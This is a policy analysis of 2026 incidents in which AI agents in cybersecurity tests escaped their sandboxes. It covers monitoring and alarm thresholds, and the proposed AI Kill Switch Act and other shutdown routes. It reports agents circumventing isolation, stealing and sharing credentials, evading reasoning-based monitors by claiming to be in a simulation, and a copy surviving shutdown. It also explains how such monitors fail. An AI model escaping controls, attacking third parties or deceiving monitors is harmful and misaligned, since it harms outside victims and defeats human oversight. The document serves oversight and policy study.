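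This gap in coverage probably mattered more than the quality of the monitors, because even a poor monitor could have raised an alarm if it had been running. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 700 agents took part in the attack. If a monitor had only a 1% chance of noticing each agent, and those chances were independent, the probability of at least one alarm would have been 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or 99.9%. The actual probability might have been lower, because the agents reasoned in similar ways and could have fooled the monitor together.

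OpenAI claims its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI made its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so the claim is weaker evidence of how they would perform in an unfamiliar one. OpenAI does not say how many false alarms the same setting would produce.

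A day's warning might also have come too late to protect another company's customer. On 9 July the agents had already broken into an application that the customer ran on Modal, a cloud service. To prevent that break-in, the page would have had to arrive at least 44 hours before the Hugging Face breach. A page also helps only if people act on it, which they did not do in June.

Anthropic tested its monitors against its own incidents and found that those relying on the model's written reasoning would have missed the case involving Claude Mythos 5. The model kept stating that it was in a simulation, so the monitor judged that no real harm was occurring. A developer should therefore also monitor network traffic, because a connection to a real company's server is evidence of a problem even if the model states that it is in a simulation.

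### Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic's failure was almost entirely in detection. It began reviewing its own test records two days after OpenAI's public disclosure. It stopped all cyber tests that same day, 23 July, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs, the earliest from April. The search took about a day, so Anthropic could have found them months earlier if it had looked.

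In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records that the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. The runs in the four incidents each lasted between 10 and 34 hours, long enough for a live monitor and a person to intervene.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had monitored some high-risk tests live but had generally reviewed only a sample of records afterwards. If a company samples 10% of its runs, it has a 10% chance of checking a single run in which an agent attacked an outsider. For the incident that involved four separate runs, the chance of checking at least one would be 34%.

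By the time Anthropic discovered the incidents, ending inference could no longer protect the victims, who still needed to know which accounts and credentials the agents had taken. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July, three days after identifying all three incidents, and the two it could reach had not noticed anything. The three days included a weekend, but a company that finds stolen credentials should warn their owner within hours.

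| Organisation | First known unauthorised activity | Discovery | Delay before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 July, after the restart | Security alert on 19 July | 11.5 days |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April | Review of records on 23–24 July | About 3 months |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | Second review in August | About 7 months |
| AISI | 25 July | Unusual outgoing data on 28 July | 3 days |
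| Meta | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Unknown |

Meta announced on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the Meta and Anthropic incidents to configuration errors, whereas OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown flaw to get out. Willison (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed the testing company, Irregular, which was also Anthropic's partner. When developers share a tester, one mistake by the tester can expose all of them, so a warning from any of them should prompt the others to check.

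Meta would not give further details of what its model did, according to an interview broadcast by WUWM (2026). In a letter to Meta's chief executive, Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned the company's real-time detection and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards. Without the dates of the attack, the alert and the stop, outsiders cannot tell whether Meta was slow to detect the attack or slow to decide to stop it.

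Google knew in July about three similar intrusions by its own model but disclosed them only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked. As Willison recounts, Google did not think they warranted disclosure because the model had caused no harm and had stopped each time it identified the target as real. One of Anthropic's models also stopped by itself, but when Anthropic re-ran it from points in the record of that incident, it usually continued the attack. Whether a model stops may be partly luck, so an incident that ended this way still deserves a full investigation.

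### Where to set the alarm

A monitor typically scores each run on how suspicious it looks, and someone must choose the score that triggers an alarm. In Anthropic's first review, which gives a realistic starting point, 6 of the 141,006 runs involved attacks on real organisations. Suppose a monitor had watched those runs live, set to one of three alarm levels. The error rates below are invented for illustration.

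| Alarm level | Harmless runs flagged | Dangerous runs caught | Dangerous runs missed | False alarms | Staff time at 30 minutes per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 6 | 0 | 1,410 | 705 hours |
| Medium | 0.1% | 5 | 1 | 141 | About 70 hours |
| High | 0.01% | 3 | 3 | 14 | 7 hours |

Dangerous runs are so rare that most alarms would be false even at the high level. At the low level, only about one alarm in 236 would be real. Staff who had dismissed 200 alarms in a row would struggle to take the next one seriously.

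Lowering the alarm level from medium to low would catch one more dangerous run but raise 1,269 more false alarms. If each false alarm ruined a run costing $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy range, the loss would be about $213,000. The false alarms would also take up about 635 hours of staff time. One break-in at a bank or hospital could easily cost more, so a low alarm level makes sense for tests of offensive agents.

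The calculation changes for an agent that a hospital relies on, because a false alarm could interrupt care. In general, stopping is worthwhile if

p > C/L

where p is the probability that the alarm is real, C is the cost of a mistaken stop and L is the loss that a correct stop would prevent. If a mistaken stop costs $1,000 and a correct one prevents a loss of $1 million, staff should stop the agent even when there is only a 0.1% chance that the alarm is real. A mistaken stop costing $100,000 would require a probability of 10%. The hospital can lower C by preparing a fallback, which would let it respond to weaker warnings.

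A second check can remove many false alarms. In its wider search, Anthropic used a simple filter for signs of internet access, which flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million records. Claude then reviewed the flagged records, which would have taken people 4.6 million hours at 30 minutes each. A live system could work similarly if the second check took seconds, but a model reviewing another model's reasoning may accept the same mistaken excuses.

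The alarm level can also vary with the task. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that worked for longer were more likely to join the board. OpenAI could have watched long runs on unsolved tasks more closely and spent less effort on other runs.

Human judgment remains a weak point at every level. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, and it is tightening the rules for dismissing warnings. A regulator could ask companies to record who dismissed each severe alert and why, and have an outsider check a sample.

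### When stopping should be automatic

Thirty minutes can be too long. On 11 July the agents shared Hugging Face's credentials with one another 26 minutes after first extracting its internal data, so a person who was paged at the first sign and used the full half-hour would have been too late to stop the credentials from spreading. In under 13 hours the agents went from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines.

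Stopping should therefore be automatic when the signal is clear and a mistaken stop does little harm. An offline test that connects to the internet meets both conditions. Anthropic now runs a classifier that looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks such actions before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic found that its live blocking monitors reliably caught the dangerous behaviour in tests against its past incidents, but they have not yet been shown to work on incidents that their designers have not seen.

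If training penalises only the escapes that the classifier detects, the model may learn to avoid detection instead of learning not to escape. Anthropic built a modified version of the classifier for its training environments to reduce this risk.

A person should still decide whether to withdraw a model from all its users, since doing so on a false alarm could cause serious harm. In the meantime, automatic controls can limit the damage by pausing the suspicious agent and blocking its network access. OpenAI wants severe problems to eventually trigger fully autonomous shutdowns, but its automatic stop failed in September, which is a good reason to keep a trained person on call as well.

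Agents can also provide some warning. A few of OpenAI's agents described the attack as unethical and refused to join, but OpenAI did not learn of the attack from them. In Anthropic's January incident, the model broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Giving every agent a way to end a task and report a problem would take little effort. It would help only with agents that choose to use it, so the monitor and the person on call would have to catch the others.

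## Ordering a shutdown by law: the AI Kill Switch Act

A company's monitors and staff can both miss a dangerous agent, or the company may notice it and decide to let it run, so the government might want to order a shutdown. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would create a power designed for such emergencies. It would require the largest AI companies to keep the means to shut down their models and allow the Secretary of Homeland Security to order them to do so.

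Lieu and Moran introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, but they had not drafted it in response. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* notes that the posted text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in.

On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the newly elected members take office on 3 January. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, also supports a kill-switch requirement. But the Senate, which has a rival bill, would also have to agree. If Congress doesn't pass the House bill by 3 January,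 it lapses and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Its prospects in the House might then improve, because Democrats will control the chamber and Lieu will hold their fourth-highest post. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cautions that divided government makes the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

### Who would have to comply

The bill applies to AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company is covered if it operates such a system or a product that incorporates one, offers the technology to others through a hosted service or programming interface, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The revenue of affiliated companies counts towards that total. Companies that provide the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use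 are exempt.

The bill counts only revenue from the AI technology, so it does not cover a retailer with billions in sales that only uses an agent to test its web shop. It could cover a software company that sells a popular product built on someone else's model. That company could cut off its own customers, but it could not stop inference on the model developer's servers.

The revenue condition could exclude new models. The $500 million must come from "such technology", which, read literally, could mean the particular model in question. On that reading, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November 2026 and earned nothing in 2025, could not bring OpenAI under the law in 2026. In 2027, only its sales from the last weeks of 2026 would count. Developers often replace their best models within months, so a model might be obsolete before it met the condition.

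A more sensible reading treats the covered technology as a category. If a company earned $500 million last year from any of its large models, it would have to be able to stop its new ones too. The bill's list of duties supports this reading, because it refers to "a covered technology of such covered entity". Even under this reading, a new laboratory with billions in investment and no sales would be exempt in its first year.

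The Department of Homeland Security could close both gaps. The bill directs it, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), to update the definitions of covered companies and technology within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The department must consider what the models can do and how companies deploy them and make their weights available, so it could add a test of measured ability to the two financial tests.

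### What a company must be able to do

CISA's rules would require each company to be able to stop inference, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The bill does not explain how a shutdown differs from stopping inference. A shutdown might include ending the harness and its scheduled tasks, because the definition of an AI system extends to software that operates autonomously by using AI. CISA should make this explicit. None of the four actions would remove a program that an agent had left on another company's machines.

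The ability to suspend a pattern of use could have made the June order against Anthropic much narrower. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, Anthropic said the order came after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards. Officials told the company to exclude foreign nationals, whom it could not identify. With that ability, they could have told it to block requests that used the researchers' method instead.

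Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, calls the response "graduated by design", with a shutdown only when nothing less will do. The Act's text is weaker, because CISA must consider requiring companies to be able to throttle a model, disable one of its capabilities or switch customers to an earlier version, but could decide not to. A company might then be unable to carry out a mild order and have to choose between doing too little and shutting everything down.

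The bill also doesn't require drills. Within 180 days, CISA would publish standards for shutting down AI systems, but companies wouldn't have to follow them. The bill requires a shutdown to be checked only after an emergency order, so companies might not learn that a switch doesn't work until they need it.

A separate clause makes this problem worse. A violation caused by a "technical defect" does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. That is fair for a minor fault in routine compliance, but the clause has no exception for emergency orders. A company whose kill switch failed in an emergency could therefore argue that it had 30 days to repair it without penalty. It would also have little reason to look for defects beforehand, since the 30 days start only when it finds one. Congress could fix this by excluding emergency orders from the clause and requiring regular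 drills.

### When the Secretary could order a stop

Before giving an order, the Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. Neither of the officials consulted has a veto. The bill recognises four kinds of incident, all of which must happen outside testing:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down, or interference with one;
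- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second of the four kinds of incident requires death, injury or financial loss. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* describes the bar as high, "at least on paper", but that is true only of this kind. Lieu mentions an agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April. If the agent ran on a large enough model, an official might call the deletion a loss of control, although one deleted database would hardly justify withdrawing a model from millions of people.

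The low bar lets the Secretary act before an agent has hurt anyone, but only after some incident has happened. The bill's supporters sometimes describe a broader power. Lieu writes that the Secretary could shut down a model that "poses a catastrophic risk". In the bill's text, evidence of a "credible risk" matters only to the graduated measures that CISA must consider when it writes its rules. If a laboratory's tests showed that a new model could disable a power grid, the Secretary could not use this bill to order the company to keep it offline. According to The Next Web, Lieu plans a stricter bill covering models before deployment.

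A weakness in a model's safeguards is not one of the four kinds of incident. This also weakens the claim in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) that the bill is an answer to the June episode and to future models with "insufficient guardrails". If a user gets around the safeguards and the model does what the user asks, it is hard to say that the model has pursued a goal of its own. The Commerce Department would probably have had to rely on export controls again.

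Any order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which should rule out a worldwide shutdown over one misused account. However, the phrase does not mention the harm the order itself would cause. CISA must consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, but the bill does not explicitly require the Secretary to do so during an emergency. A court might infer that requirement from the word "proportionate", but writing it into the bill would be safer for a hospital that depends on the model.

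### Reporting, evidence and appeal

| Step | Deadline in the bill |
|---|---|
| Company reports a covered incident | 15 days after becoming aware of it |
| Company preserves evidence, notifies users and confirms the stop | As soon as practicable after the order |
| Company asks the Secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order |
| Secretary answers | 5 days after the request; silence means refusal |
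| Company asks a federal appeals court to review the order | 60 days after the order |

Fifteen days is far too long a deadline for reporting an incident with an offensive agent. OpenAI's agents did most of their damage to Hugging Face in less than three days. A company should have to send a short warning within hours and a full report once it has investigated.

After an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, which is the data automatically recorded while it runs. Investigators could then re-run the model and compare its behaviour with the records. OpenAI (2026) says that after the July incident it deactivated and encrypted the main model involved and barred its researchers from using it, which is compatible with this requirement. But under the bill the duty to preserve evidence starts only with the order. By then, a company that keeps records for a short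 time might already have deleted those of the first break-in.

The company must also confirm that it has carried out the order, and CISA must check this through an audit, telemetry, an inspection or other forensic work. A company's confirmation is not enough, as OpenAI's late discovery of a surviving copy in July showed. The bill sets no deadline for CISA's check, so the government could discover a surviving copy just as late.

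A request for reconsideration does not suspend the order. This makes sense in a real emergency, because an agent could do great harm while lawyers argued. But a mistaken order could stand for a week if the company used its full 48 hours and the Secretary took all five days. A company with a strong argument might get relief sooner, because the bill does not require it to wait for the Secretary before going to the appeals court, and does not remove the court's usual power to suspend a government order during a case.

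Only the company that receives the order can use this procedure. A hospital that loses access to the model has no right of appeal under the bill, even though its patients might have more to lose than the company. The bill sets no end date for an order and no conditions for lifting it. After a mistaken order, the company might have to prove that its model was safe without knowing what evidence would satisfy the Secretary.

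### Would it have applied to the OpenAI incident?

Lieu and Moran cite the attack on Hugging Face as a reason to pass the bill, but the bill might not have covered that attack, because an incident counts only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment that simulates real conditions and uses adversarial methods to find flaws.

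OpenAI would have a good argument that the exclusion applied. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a planned set of tasks, and OpenAI describes them as pursuing "a rather narrow testing goal" throughout the attack. If the sandbox leaked, the exercise may not have met the definition of red-teaming, because the environment was no longer controlled. But it could still have been "other structured testing", which the bill does not define or require to take place in a controlled environment. HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* concludes that the episode would fall outside the law. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* (2026) says only that it may not qualify.

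The government could answer that the test ended when the agents left the sandbox. Hugging Face's servers were not part of ExploitGym, and Hugging Face had not agreed to an attack. OpenAI itself calls the agents' actions unintended and says the agents circumvented the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. Courts often interpret a general phrase by the specific term beside it, so "other structured testing" could mean other tests in controlled conditions. This reading also fits the exclusion's likely purpose, which is to let a company provoke a model into resisting shutdown in a sealed laboratory without triggering a federal emergency. That purpose does not require exempting an attack on a third party.

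The second reading makes much better policy, but the first fits the words slightly better. The sponsors' press release is weak evidence for the second, because it can't change the text. The drafting history doesn't settle the matter either, because the exclusion predates public knowledge of the attack and the drafters probably weren't thinking of a test that escaped. An order based on the second reading could face a serious challenge in court.

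Lieu argues in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that unauthorised hacks by advanced models make the bill urgent. The hacks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that summer all began in tests, so if the first reading is right, the bill would have covered none of them. It might more easily cover an escape during training, since training a model is different from testing it.

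CISA could not solve the problem through its yearly rules, because the bill lets it update the definitions of covered companies and technology but not of covered incidents. Congress could solve it with one sentence limiting the exclusion to actions against systems whose owners have agreed to the test. The exclusion would then stop applying as soon as an agent attacked anyone else's system, even if the developer called it a test.

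OpenAI would have a second defence, because the model that led the attack was an internal prototype that it never meant to release. The bill covers companies that make "such technology" available to third parties. If the phrase refers to each model separately, the bill did not cover OpenAI for the prototype. If it refers to a category, OpenAI qualified through the models it sells, and the prototype was also covered, provided it passed the $100 million computing test. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, reports that the prototype was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the test would probably give the same result for both models.

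GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack. The government could have based an order on that model alone, but the order might not have reached the prototype, which did most of the damage. It would also have been disproportionate to withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol from ordinary customers for what it did in a research test with reduced safeguards.

The last legal question is whether the agents pursued an unintended goal. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a think tank, says the system "was directed to do something, and then did it". OpenAI directed the agents to solve the tasks, but not to steal the answers. The bill's examples of loss of control also include changing safety restrictions without permission. The government would probably win this point if it got past the exclusion for testing.

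Even if the bill had clearly applied, it would have done little for Hugging Face, because the attack ended before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. OpenAI's report to the government would have been due around 3 August, almost two weeks after OpenAI told the public. The bill might have helped afterwards, when CISA's inspectors could have looked for the copy that OpenAI missed.

### What disobedience would cost

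A company that violates the bill's ordinary requirements could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day. The maximum rises to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, including by ignoring an order. The government could impose a penalty only after giving notice and an opportunity for a hearing. It would have to consider the gravity of the violation, the company's good faith and whether the company had disclosed the problem voluntarily.

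Whether $20 million is a large sum depends on the company. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, which had 92 days. Its average daily revenue was therefore

$17 billion / 92 ≈ $185 million

and the maximum penalty would be about 11% of that. For a company that only just met the bill's revenue condition, the same penalty would be almost 15 times its daily revenue from the technology.

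| Company | Average daily revenue | $2 million penalty | $20 million penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One with $500 million a year from covered AI | $1.4 million | 146% of revenue | 1,460% of revenue |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $185 million | 1.1% of revenue | 11% of revenue |

The penalty would therefore deter the smallest covered companies far more than the largest, which are likely to have the most capable models. Suppose the Secretary ordered Anthropic to withdraw a model that brought in 40% of its revenue. Over a week, the company would lose about $517 million in sales by obeying, or pay at most $140 million for refusing. Switching off the model would also save running costs, but even if those savings equalled half of the lost sales, obeying would still cost about $259 million, more than the maximum penalty.

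Open defiance seems unlikely, because this comparison leaves out other reasons to obey. CISA could refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a federal court to order compliance, and defying a court is much riskier than paying a daily fine. A company that kept a dangerous agent running could also face huge claims from the agent's victims. Anthropic complied with the June order even though it meant withdrawing two models worldwide.

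Slow reporting is a more realistic danger. If a company reported an incident 15 days late, the maximum penalty at $2 million a day would be $30 million, or about four hours of Anthropic's revenue. The report could lead to an order that cost far more, so managers would have a financial reason to keep debating whether an event counted as an incident. Daily penalties are also a crude incentive during an attack, because a company pays the same whether it takes two hours or 20 to stop an agent. Congress could tie the maximum to the company's revenue and add a separate penalty for missing a deadline stated in the order.

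### Misuse and a false baseline

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Thierer mainly objects that the government is more likely to misuse the power or cause unforeseen problems than to stop an emergency. He also sees a danger to free speech. Reason cites a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which failed partly because of fears that government control of the internet could threaten speech and create a single point of failure. The Next Web describes a more immediate reason for concern. The administration that would hold the new power had barred Anthropic from federal use after the company refused to let Claude power autonomous warfare and mass surveillance.

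Lieu replies that the government already has such a power and used it badly in June, with a "blunt trade instrument". Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises a similar argument by Alan Rozenshtein, that the federal government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent standard for using it. The bill would at least require an incident, a proportionate response and a report to Congress explaining the decision, and would give the company a defined route to court.

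However, the bill would not limit export controls, so an official who could not show that an incident had occurred could still do what the Commerce Department did in June. The bill's new power is also easier to abuse than its sponsors suggest. An official who wanted to punish a company could search for any case in which its model had concealed an action from a monitor or pursued an unintended goal, and would probably find one among the millions of actions that models take each day. If the resulting order shut down all of Anthropic's models, the company would lose about $1.3 billion in revenue in the week before the Secretary had to answer its request.

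The rule on suspending accounts also supports Thierer's concern about free speech. Companies must be able to suspend an account that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or the company's terms of service, and an order issued after a covered incident could include this measure. A Secretary could try to use it against a journalist or political opponent, although a court should find such an order disproportionate if it had nothing to do with the incident. Removing the reference to terms of service would do little harm, because companies can already enforce their own terms.

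A short time limit on shutdown orders would protect better against misuse. The Secretary could still respond to an emergency by ordering an immediate shutdown, but the order would end after, say, seven days unless a judge found enough evidence to extend it. For a shutdown that affects a whole model, the judge could also require evidence of serious harm or a clear danger of it. The government would then have to defend its decision before the shutdown could put the company out of business.

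Thierer's second objection is that companies would treat the legal requirements as a "false baseline of safety", satisfy them and stop competing to do better. The Act's text gives this objection some support. A company could meet the main requirement with a switch it had never tested under pressure, then tell customers that it complied with federal law. The 30-day period for repairing defects would make that even easier.

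The sponsors can answer that a low baseline is better than none. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, notes that no law now guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful models. Companies could still offer more than the legal minimum, and customers who depend on a model have good reason to ask for it. Thierer predicts that competition on safety would weaken but offers little evidence. Reason also compares the bill with drone regulation, blaming years of approvals and paperwork for America's lack of a commercial drone industry. The bill requires no approval before a company releases a model, so its effect on innovation should be much smaller.

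Thierer also warns that the bill could put American developers at a disadvantage because it does not govern Chinese systems. Building the switch would probably not burden a company with $500 million in AI revenue much. Foreign customers' concern that Washington might use it could matter more. The Next Web cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had told American diplomats to play down fears of a US "kill switch" over AI. The June order had already given those customers a reason to worry, and a law with narrow conditions and quick judicial review might worry them less than the present uncertainty does.

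The sponsors cite a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to keep a shutdown capability. According to the press release, the question was about what companies must be able to do, so the result is weak evidence of whether voters want the Secretary of Homeland Security to decide when they do it. Congress could separate the two parts of the bill and pass the duty to maintain a switch, strengthened with regular drills, even if lawmakers needed longer to agree on who should be able to order its use.

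## Other legal routes to a shutdown

Congress could leave the kill switch with the companies, a state could order shutdowns itself, and officials and courts already have powers over AI under laws written mostly for other purposes. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that current proposals leave it "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off, and when using it would be justified. These questions, along with the right to challenge an order, are useful for comparing the alternatives to the House bill.

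| Route | Who decides | Grounds for a stop | Who must act | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Emergency Button Act (proposed) | The developer | The developer's own judgment | The developer | None needed, as there is no government order |
| California panel's plan (proposed) | State officials | A company refuses to contain a dangerous system | The developer | For the legislature to settle |
| US export controls | The Commerce Department | A national-security concern | The exporting company | Very limited |
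| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The European Commission | The measure is necessary and appropriate | The model's provider | EU courts |
| Injunction | A judge | A likely violation of law and irreparable harm | The defendant | Appeal |

### How people have stopped harmful AI so far

Perez looked for evidence in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. In May 2026 it held 1,480 incidents, the earliest from 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop classification rules, then had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400 by whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez resolved the models' disagreements under rules registered in advance and dropped the incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

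| Outcome | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody or something stopped the system | 241 | 20% |
| No stop, although one was available | 340 | 28% |
| No stop, because nobody had the legal authority | 506 | 42% |
| No stop, because the technology did not exist | 126 | 10% |

A usable stop was missing in 632 incidents, or 52%. Financial Express overstated this share as roughly 80%, which is the share of incidents in which nobody stopped the system, including 340 in which somebody could have.

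In four-fifths of those 632 incidents, the legal authority to shut the system down was missing. A typical case is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial bias, and switching it off would have been easy, but the courts that heard the challenges let it continue, and no other body was responsible for withdrawing it.

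For agents, the pattern is the reverse. Among systems that acted over many steps with little supervision, Perez found 35 incidents in which a stop was possible but missing, and in 30 of them the technology was missing. A law that only lets an official order a stop would do little in such cases, because nobody could carry out the order.

However, the 30 cases included 15 vehicles, 8 robots and only 6 software agents. The data also end before the attacks of summer 2026, so the study contains very little evidence about offensive agents.

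The finding about legal authority has weaknesses of its own. Perez's rules classified fake images and similar content spread through online platforms as a legal gap, on the ground that victims mainly lacked a legal remedy. Someone who thought the main obstacle was the difficulty of detecting such content would count many of these cases as technical. The two models also agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60% of incidents. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.32. It is defined as

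κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. With pₒ = 0.60 and κ = 0.32, pₑ is about 0.41, so the models did only moderately better than chance. When Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed, 5 needed correction.

### Leaving the decision to the developer

Companies carried out 76 of the 241 stops that Perez counted. In 2016, for instance, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day after it began producing racist messages. Agencies carried out 58 stops, courts 41, and platforms and cloud providers 34. Automatic cut-offs accounted for only 32.

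Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, sponsored the AI Emergency Button Act (S. 5417), which would require anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States to equip it with a kill switch but leave the developer to decide when to use it. In September 2026 Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it.

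According to the Turkish outlet Anews, Paul objected that an open-ended mandate could affect search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into programs that analyse prescriptions, and proposed that a bipartisan committee first study the dangers of superintelligent AI. Kennedy refused because another study could mean further delay.

A capability threshold could supply the definition of "advanced" that Paul rightly says is needed. The law could also put the duty on the company that runs the model, so a clinic using a prescription checker would not have to build anything.

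A more serious problem is that the developer may not want to stop. Withdrawing a popular model costs money, and staff may underestimate the danger, as OpenAI's did when they let the ExploitGym run continue in June. An advantage of Kennedy's approach is that no official could use the switch to punish a company. Congress could keep that advantage and still discourage delay by making a developer liable for harm that occurs after it had good reason to stop.

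### California's path to a state order

California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Developers of the largest models would have needed the ability to shut down a model, its training and any modified versions they controlled. They would also have had to describe in advance the conditions for a shutdown and consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure. In some circumstances, operators of large computing clusters would have needed a shutdown capability too. The bill would not have let an official order a shutdown.

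Newsom returned to the idea on 18 September 2026 with an executive order asking state officials and outside experts for recommendations by 16 November. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) notes that the order did not require any company to install a switch. Newsom had signed the auditing bills SB 813 and AB 1405 the week before.

The panel's November report went further than SB 1047. It recommended letting state officials order an immediate shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, according to CalMatters. The company would get the first chance to act, and it probably knows how to stop its own agent with the least disruption. Requiring a refusal would also make the power harder to abuse than the one in the House bill, because a minor incident would not be enough to justify a shutdown.

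The difficulty is deciding what counts as a refusal. A company under pressure might say it is still investigating, and an offensive agent could do great damage in the meantime. Legislators could set a deadline and treat a company as having refused if it hasn't stopped the agent within, say, an hour of an official request. They should also cover a company that tries to stop an agent and fails, as OpenAI's automatic system did in September. In that case, a second order to the developer might achieve nothing, and officials would need the power to give orders to its cloud provider too.

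Officials also need to hear about the danger in time. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Perez points out that neither this law nor New York's similar RAISE Act gives the agency that receives the report any power to interrupt the model. The panel would shorten the 15-day deadline to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. A contractor might be the only outsider who knows that a laboratory has ignored an alarm.

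Even with faster reporting, the power might not apply to an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The panel considered only catastrophic risk, which state law defines as an event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or damage. If the legislature used the same definition for shutdown orders, officials could act against an agent attacking a power grid but would struggle to justify stopping one that was stealing a company's passwords. The legislature could avoid this problem by setting a lower threshold for stopping a single agent and using the catastrophic standard only for withdrawing a whole model.

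None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to seek "real shutdown authority". In Congress, the FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. Shutdown orders are not on that list, but a state that could not require reports would often not know when to order a shutdown. A November outline from Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal rules.

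### Export controls as an improvised switch

The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models covered only foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality.

The inclusion of employees reflects a long-standing rule in export law that giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. Answering a customer's question is less clearly an export, since the customer receives text and the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. A court might have had to decide that point if Anthropic had sued.

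The government never published the order or its legal basis, and Perez notes that it disclosed no specific national-security finding. The government cited only a method of bypassing the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set by statute.

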